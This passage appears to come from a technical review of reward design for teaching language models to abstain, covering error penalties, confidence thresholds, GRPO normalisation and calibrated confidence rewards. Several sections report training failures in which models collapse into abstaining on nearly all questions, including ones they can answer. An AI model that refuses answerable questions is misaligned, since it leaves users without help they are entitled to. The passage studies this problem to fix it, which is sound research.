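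Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that abstains when unsure therefore gets lower published scores than an otherwise identical model that guesses. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. The researchers establish which response scores highest, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from the scoring. They also show that some of the errors begin in pretraining.

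### The confidence threshold

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9. A developer who wants a threshold of t needs a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), which is 3 for a threshold of 75%.

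The table shows the expected reward for answering three questions, on which the model has different chances of being correct.

| Chance of being correct | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −2.50 |

With no penalty, the model should answer all three questions, giving on average 1.95 correct answers and 1.05 wrong ones. With λ = 1 it should abstain on the last, giving 1.65 correct and 0.35 wrong. With λ = 4 it should answer only the first, giving 0.95 correct and 0.05 wrong. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 4 loses 0.7 correct answers to avoid 0.3 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

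The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the system should classify only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%, the same as λ = 4. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the chance of being right is above the threshold, not its exact value.

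An abstention need not earn 0. If it earns a, answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) is above a, so the threshold becomes

p > (λ + a) / (1 + λ)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the same rule as a ratio of the costs of abstaining, answering wrongly and answering correctly. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention a and a wrong answer −λ, subtracting a from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − a does not change which response is best. Rewarding abstentions is therefore equivalent to giving them 0 and raising the penalty for a wrong answer to (λ + a)/(1 − a). For example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 have the same 75% threshold as rewards of 1, 0 and −3. The advantages are also identical after GRPO's normalisation.

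Chow assumed that the system's probabilities are known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later work found that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates have considerable errors. RL does not require the model to state a probability, but the model can learn to abstain selectively only if its internal computations contain some information about whether its answer is likely to be right.

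### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version of this reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so λ = 1. They used GRPO to train two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with a language model as the verifier. A second set of RL runs used a two-valued reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers.

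They also compared the method with prompting, ordinary SFT and several methods designed to reduce guessing, including R-Tuning and RLKF. For R-Tuning, a form of SFT, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if none was correct. RLKF is an earlier RL method for training models to decline questions outside their knowledge. The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG when the model could read retrieved documents.

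| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| RL, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward more than halved the share of wrong answers and raised accuracy by 7.8 points. The gain in accuracy probably comes from RL in general, since the two-valued reward raised it more. Compared with the two-valued reward, penalising errors lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. If the two models differed only in whether they abstained, the extra abstentions were on questions that the model trained with the two-valued reward answered correctly about 16% of the time. That is far below the 50% threshold, so abstaining was the right choice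 on average.

Accuracy fell when the models had to answer from memory, without retrieved documents. Llama's correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7% of questions, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%. Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, and its wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7%. After training, Qwen abstained on about two thirds of the questions, and nearly three quarters of the answers it still gave were correct, compared with 39% before. A developer who judged these models by accuracy alone would reject both, despite the drop in wrong answers.

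The behaviour carried over to other kinds of question, with some loss of precision. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the Llama model with retrieval answered 31% of the questions and got slightly under half of those right, so a model that always abstained would have scored a little higher under λ = 1. On grade-school mathematics, the same training reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%. The R-Tuning model did much worse there, abstaining on 91% of the problems although it could solve most of them before training.

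### Separate models for different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied λ itself in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried prompting alone, telling 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics, and none abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. On harder science questions, some models did abstain more often when penalties were stated. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of these questions with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100.

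The researchers then trained a separate model for each value of λ. Their main experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers to a few percent or less. These models abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, although the prompts did not include difficulty labels.

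Competition mathematics is a more realistic test. The next table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems. Selective accuracy is the share of answered problems that the model got right.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
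| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from having any penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced correct answers by 0.9 points and wrong ones by 5.2 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced correct answers by 19 points and wrong ones by 2.5 points, a loss of more than seven correct answers for each error avoided. Settings from λ = 1 to λ = 5 are hard to tell apart. The model trained with λ = 2 scores slightly worse than the one trained with λ = 1, even when the scoring deducts 2 for each error.

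Coverage fell much faster on medical examination questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model got 50% of them right when trained without a penalty. When trained with λ = 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With λ = 5, it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. The pattern was similar on a second medical test with much longer questions, which the models had not seen in training.

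### Passing questions between models

Models with different penalties can also form what Mohamadi and colleagues call a cascade. Each question goes first to the most cautious model. If that model abstains, the question goes to the model with the next-highest penalty, and so on down to the model with λ = 0. The system returns the first answer any model gives.

On the mathematics problems, a cascade through all five models got 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model did slightly better, at 91.1%, but needed about ten times as many calls. Stopping the cascade before the last model gave 88.5% correct, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% abstentions.

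The λ = 1 model got 87.6% correct and 6.3% wrong with a single call, so the three more cautious models ahead of it added little. Asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained, up to 16 times, raised its accuracy to 90.3% with an average of 1.43 calls. This is at least as good as the full cascade and requires only one trained model. On the logic puzzles, asking again up to 64 times raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, compared with 88.1% for the cascade. It also raised the share of wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. An abstention is a useful sign that a question needs more work, but these results give little reason to train a family of models. A cascade would be easier to justify if the later stages used a larger model or a human expert.

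### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical multiple-choice questions. They kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2.

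| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The threshold may explain why Granite changes abruptly between a = −0.25 and a = 0, while Qwen changes gradually. A model that cannot distinguish the questions it knows from those it doesn't has the same chance of being right on every question, equal to its overall accuracy. It should therefore answer everything when the threshold is below that accuracy and nothing when the threshold is above it. Granite's accuracy before training was about 47%, and its abrupt change occurs as the threshold passes from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen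 started at about 67%, further above these thresholds. Neither model fits this extreme case exactly. Granite, for example, was right on about 70% of the questions it still answered at a = 0.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points may be due to chance. Training also compares less favourably with the untrained model when that model is offered an "I don't know" option. With this option, untrained Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training with a = 0 left the share of wrong answers unchanged and lowered accuracy by about ten points.

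On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before RL, and RL with a = −0.25 did not change that. Jha and colleagues therefore first used SFT to teach it to answer "I don't know" to a random 30% of medical questions. After RL on mathematics with a = −0.5, this model gave 26% wrong answers, about half as many as the original model, and 35% correct ones. The version without that SFT reached 66% correct and 34% wrong, so teaching the model to abstain reduced correct answers by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8.

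Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with different rewards for abstaining. Their evaluation score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1. The last column shows the score recalculated with a penalty of 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, error costs 1 | Score, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
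| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. This holds when the score matches that reward. But when the score deducts 3 for each error, which corresponds to a training reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the model trained with that reward does best.

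### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for a question that the model nearly always gets right as for one that it nearly always gets wrong. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set it separately for each question when training search agents, which are models that look for evidence in several steps before they answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers first estimate the agent's success rate p on each training question, with a minimum of 0.05, and then set the basic reward for abstaining to

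a = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.37 on a question the agent gets right 10% of the time, but only 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. A correction during training lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than these estimates imply and raises it when the agent abstains less.

If the agent's current chance of success equals the estimate, p, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p + p^γ exceeds 1. The threshold for p is 50% when γ = 1 and about 25% when γ = 0.2, so a lower γ encourages the agent to answer more often.

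The table compares this method with fixed rewards. All the agents learned to search during SFT, before RL began, and the results are averages over three sets of multi-step questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
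| By question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| By question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

At a moderate level of caution, setting the reward separately for each question is clearly better than using a fixed reward. With γ = 0.2, the agent makes about as many errors as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of correct answers is 4 points higher. At a high level of caution, the advantage nearly disappears. The agents with γ = 1 and a fixed reward of 0.6 differ by 2 points in both correct and wrong answers.

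A weakness of the method is that the reward depends on how difficult a question usually is, not on what the agent found this time. If a search fails on a question that the agent normally gets right, abstaining earns almost no reward and a wild guess may still be rewarded. The difficulty estimate also comes from an earlier version of the agent, so the reward can still discourage answering questions that have since become easier.

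### Choosing λ

In principle, λ should come from what the outcomes are worth to the people who use the model. If a correct answer has a benefit B, a wrong answer does harm C, and an abstention is worth A, then the equivalent penalty is

λ = (C + A) / (B − A)

The right penalty depends on what happens after an abstention as well as on the harm from an error. Suppose a correct answer saves an office worker 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20. If an abstention neither saves nor wastes time, λ is 4 and the threshold is 80%. If the system passes the question to a colleague when the model abstains, and this saves the worker 3 minutes, λ rises to 11.5 and the threshold to 92%. If an abstention wastes a minute, λ falls to about 3.2 and the threshold to 76%.

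Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A general assistant serves both people playing quizzes and people checking drug doses. Suppose the right penalty for an error is 1 for half of its users and 9 for the other half. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups does best with the average penalty, λ = 5, which gives a confidence threshold of 83%. It withholds answers with a 70% chance of being right from users who would want them, and gives answers with an 85% chance to users who would rather have none. For tests, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, which requires a model that can adjust to it.

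A single λ also penalises all errors on a question equally, so a date that is wrong by one day receives the same penalty as one that is wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories do not capture such differences. A developer can partly correct for this by setting a higher penalty for some kinds of question, such as those about medicines.

A penalty that reflects the harm from errors can still make a model abstain too often to be useful. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets the threshold at 99%, yet their own medical model, trained with λ = 10, abstained on 99.6% of the questions. They sensibly recommend choosing λ by looking at the rates of errors and abstentions on a development set. The calculation above determines when an answer is worth giving, while the development set shows whether the model can give enough such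 answers to be useful. If it can't, it may be better to conclude that the model is not ready for the task than to lower the penalty.

### Blanket abstention

A common objection to error penalties is that the model may learn to abstain on everything, since "I don't know" is easy to write and never loses points. This has happened in several of these experiments, though not always for the same reason. It helps to check whether any available model would score higher at the chosen penalty than one that always abstains.

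At λ = 10, abstaining on every medical question was close to the best available policy, because the model was not accurate enough to offset the penalty. The model trained with λ = 5 got 6.3% of the questions right and 0.9% wrong, which would give it a negative score with a penalty of 10 per error.

On the logic puzzles, however, the model trained with λ = 20 abstained every time and scored 0. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 under the same penalty, so training with λ = 20 failed to find a much better policy. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained search agents without SFT. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions, although answering should earn more on average at any success rate above 5%. The agent trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining answered 49% of questions correctly.

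An unreliable verifier can have the same effect. Suppose it rejects a fraction g of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The threshold then rises to

p > λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − g))

With λ = 4 and g = 0.2, the right-hand side equals 1, so even a model that is always right gains nothing by answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model got almost no questions right and abstained on about 96%. A developer who raises λ therefore needs a verifier whose false-rejection rate g is below 1/(1 + λ).

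Other results show that an error penalty can produce selective abstention. On a set of CRAG questions that almost none of the compared methods could answer, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, whereas models trained by ordinary SFT or with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong. The TruthRL model abstained on only 24% of the full benchmark. In the logic experiment with λ = 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80, when the model seemed to be abstaining indiscriminately. By step 300 the rate had fallen to about 10%, while the model continued to abstain on more than 95% of the hard puzzles.

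## Why a trained model may not follow the intended penalty

An error penalty of λ should teach a model to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The policy with the highest expected reward does this, but training may not reach it. GRPO's normalisation can remove the effect of the penalty's size, and a model can stop answering questions it would get right.

### How normalisation erases the penalty

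If a group of responses earns only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. With rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, the size of the penalty therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. A model that always answers a question produces no such groups, and one that almost always abstains produces few.

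Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, worked out what a model learns when it seldom answers. Suppose one of G responses is an answer that earns r and the others are abstentions that earn 0. The mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r| · √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the answer is

(r − r/G) / (|r| · √(G − 1)/G) = sign(r) · √(G − 1)

In a group of eight, the advantage is +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 100. The effective penalty is therefore always 1. If the answer is correct with probability q, its average advantage is (2q − 1) · √(G − 1), where G is the group size, which is positive when q is above one half.

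With λ = 4.5, for example, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. On a question that it gets right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 points on average. But when only one response in a group answers, the average advantage of that response is +1.06, so training makes answering more likely.

When the model answers more often, groups contain all three outcomes and the update again pushes in the intended direction. On questions between the two thresholds, 50% and 82%, training therefore discourages answering when the model answers often and encourages it when the model answers rarely. The chance of answering settles at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, so it depends on the group size G rather than on the penalty.

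Che and colleagues confirmed the formula by calculating the average update over every possible group, for penalties from 1 to 9. They also trained a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model, using real questions, and the size of the penalty again made no difference at low answer rates. Methods that only subtract a mean, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, do not have this problem.

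### Stating the target in the prompt

The same cancellation probably explains why an early attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). Each training prompt stated a randomly chosen confidence threshold p, and the penalty for a wrong answer was p/(1 − p). After GRPO, the abstention rate of their 4-billion-parameter model hardly depended on the threshold. The model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from mixing many thresholds, while Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to adapt to every penalty.

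He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a cause that is easier to fix. When they reproduced ERT, most groups of eight contained only one or two distinct rewards, and groups with all three became rarer during training. Abstention rates were almost the same across targets of 10%, 50% and 90% throughout training, even when they doubled the group size to 16.

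Their own method, RLEC, also states the target in the prompt but subtracts only the group mean. The size of the penalty then matters, which creates a new difficulty. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a few such groups can dominate an update. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)ᵇ. A correct answer earns (1 − p)ᵇ, a wrong one −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and an abstention 0. Answering earns on average

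(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ · (q − p)

which is positive exactly when q is above p. Changing b changes the strength of the signal but not the threshold.

| Target | Correct, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Correct, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

With b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. It did not learn to distinguish them when b was fixed at 1. The likely reason is that the rewards for correct and wrong answers then differ by 1 at every target, as the table shows, so a group without abstentions produces the same advantages whatever the target. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

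He and colleagues trained two pretrained Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and on factual questions, some with the relevant passages removed. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT or a fixed penalty of 1 hardly responded to the target. When the team put the standard deviation back into RLEC, the abstention rates for different targets converged again, which is the most direct evidence that normalisation caused the earlier failure.

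A model may miss the stated target, since 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall is largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The smaller model gets under 5% of them right when it has to answer. Averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%, its selective accuracy on this set was 38 points too low, compared with 45 points for a model that is always wrong. On competition mathematics, selective accuracy generally met the target, even at targets slightly above the training range.

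RLEC reduced accuracy only slightly. With a target of zero, the smaller model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary RL for correctness. He and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance.

Dropping the standard deviation can cause problems when reward terms differ in scale, and may have done so in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment. RLEC has only one reward term, but a developer who adds others would need to put them on a similar scale first.

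### Collapse into abstention

A model may stop answering almost everything even when the penalty keeps its full size. Che and colleagues attribute this to a factor shared by the reward and the KL anchor.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a given question instead of abstaining. Write it as P = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a number that the model computes from the question. Answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is P · m. Because the derivative of P with respect to v is P(1 − P), the reward pushes v by

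P(1 − P) · m

The anchor penalises the distance from the starting probability P₀ = σ(v₀). For a choice between two actions,

KL = P · log(P/P₀) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − P₀))

The derivative of this with respect to P is log(P/(1 − P)) − log(P₀/(1 − P₀)), which equals v − v₀. Multiplying by P(1 − P) again gives the derivative with respect to v. The total push on v is therefore

P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

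As P approaches zero, the factor in front shrinks the effects of both the reward and the anchor. The table shows this for a question with m = −0.5, a model that initially answers 88% of the time, and β = 0.01.

| Chance of answering | Shared factor | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.045 | +0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0050 | +0.0007 |
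| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0005 | +0.0001 |

The two forces would balance only when v had fallen by 50, when the chance of answering would be about 10⁻²¹. The anchor also penalizes complete abstention only slightly. At P = 0, the KL divergence is log(1/(1 − P₀)), or 2.1 here, which reduces the reward by just 0.02 points.

On a question with negative m, the model should abstain. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate v for every question would end up close to the intended rule. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so lowering v on hard questions can also lower it on questions the model knows. Once the model has almost stopped answering those too, the same tiny factor shrinks the reward that should get it to answer them again.

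The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decision to answer depends on parameters shared between questions, and on an internal signal with a limited range.
- Abstention is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the models that Che and colleagues analyse. Reversing the KL divergence would also help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as P approached zero.

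To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with λ = 4.5 on short factual questions. The model's initial accuracy was 15% to 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. Its first token had to be a symbol for either answering or abstaining, which let the researchers measure P exactly. They used a KL anchor and RLOO, so normalisation could not have erased the penalty.

On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control without the reward updates from the hard questions, but with the same anchor and random numbers, the median stayed at 1.000. This shows that those updates had made the model stop answering the easy questions. At the end of training,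 the reward gradient in the collapsed models was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A developer watching the average reward could mistake a model that always abstains for a success. Suppose the model is right on 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones. Answering everything earns −2.36 per question, always abstaining earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns about 0.15. Always abstaining therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything. Measuring how often the model answers questions it is known to get right would reveal the problem much sooner.

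The training mixture also matters. With the same figures, easy questions would have to make up 81% of the mixture for answering everything to break even at λ = 4.5, compared with 36% at λ = 1.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the median chance of answering collapsed to about 0.0001, stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, and returned to 1.0 before step 8,000. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. This was a single run. The collapse resembles the temporary blanket abstention in the logic experiment of Mohamadi and colleagues, although they did not test for this mechanism.

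These results do not contradict TruthRL's success. TruthRL used λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Che and colleagues also think its training questions may not have met the condition that answering everything loses reward. That is plausible for Llama with retrieved documents. But before training, Qwen without retrieved documents got far more test questions wrong than right, and it still did not collapse. The conditions are therefore better treated as a warning that a run may collapse than as a prediction that it will.

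Che and colleagues also used a deliberately difficult mixture, one family of models and a forced choice at the first token. They did not test models that abstain in their own words, and their theory leaves out common features of training such as clipping. RLEC, which keeps abstention as an action, did not collapse. One reason may be that its training includes many low targets, at which answering usually earns more reward than abstaining.

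### Rewarding an honest confidence report

Another remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. For this to work, the model must earn the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly.

A proper scoring rule does this: its expected score is best when the report equals the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected penalty is

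q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c = q. With q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The square is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between Y and c would average 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The reward also pushes c by 2(q − c), which does not shrink as c approaches zero. A model that reports zero confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time is pushed strongly towards 0.7. Since the model always answers, every response also provides evidence about whether it was correct. If the model writes its confidence as a token, the push can again shrink as the confidence nears zero or one, but Che and colleagues expect little harm from this because language models usually start out overconfident.

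The Brier score is not enough by itself, because it rewards predictable failure as much as predictable success. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. The reward therefore needs a term for correctness, with weight α:

r = α · Y − (Y − c)²

When the report is honest, the expected reward is

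αq − q(1 − q) = q² + (α − 1)q

and its slope with respect to q is 2q + α − 1. With α = 0, the slope is negative whenever q is below one half, so the model gains by becoming worse at hard questions. With α = 1, the slope is positive except at q = 0, where it vanishes. A model that is always wrong and honest about it then has almost no incentive to improve. Any weight above 1 gives a positive slope everywhere. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10% earns 0.01 with α = 1 and 0.11 with α = 2.

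*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight of 1 in a method called RLCR. It proves that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. This is consistent with the argument for a larger weight, which concerns how fast a model learns when it is almost always wrong. The method also worked in experiments with a weight of 1, so a larger weight is a sensible precaution but has not been proven necessary.

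They also show that not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. With α = 1, a model that gives an answer with a 5% chance of being right and honestly reports 5% confidence gets an average reward of −0.15, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Raising α only moves the problem to answers that are less likely to be correct.

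The RLCR reward is closely related to the error penalty. Suppose that at threshold p an answer earns 1 − p if it is correct and −p if it is wrong, and that the system gives the answer only when c is at least p. Adding up the reward over all thresholds gives

∫₀ᶜ (Y − p) dp = cY − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cY − c², which equals Y − (Y − c)² because Y is 0 or 1. RLCR therefore trains for every threshold at once, weighting them equally, and the user can choose one later. Wu and colleagues derived their Brier-type reward this way after ERT failed. After training on mathematics, their 4-billion-parameter model was about as well calibrated on factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer of them correctly.

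Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter pretrained Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. They used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization or a KL anchor. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

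| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty before reporting a confidence only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's error was still large, at 0.21, so a developer who wants 80% selective accuracy there cannot simply set the confidence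 threshold at 80%.

Low calibration error is also not enough for good abstention. A model that is right 73% of the time and reports 73% confidence on every question has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the mathematics experiment, RLCR scored 0.67 and the separate classifier scored 0.78, although their calibration errors were the same.

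He et al. compared RLCR with RLEC by applying an external threshold to the confidence RLCR reported. On a score that counts both correct answers and errors at each target, RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 versus 0.214), and RLEC did better with the 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 versus 0.236). At the same coverage, the two 30-billion-parameter models made similar numbers of errors. RLEC's clearer advantage was finer control, because it responded to much smaller changes in the target, while RLCR reported confidence only in multiples of 0.1.

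Che and colleagues tested confidence reports on the mixture that had caused the collapse, with α = 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy also rose. However, a small trained component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that a confidence written by the model would work as well.

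### What a stated confidence measures

The confidence a model reports may reflect how willing it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026) tested this with eight models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

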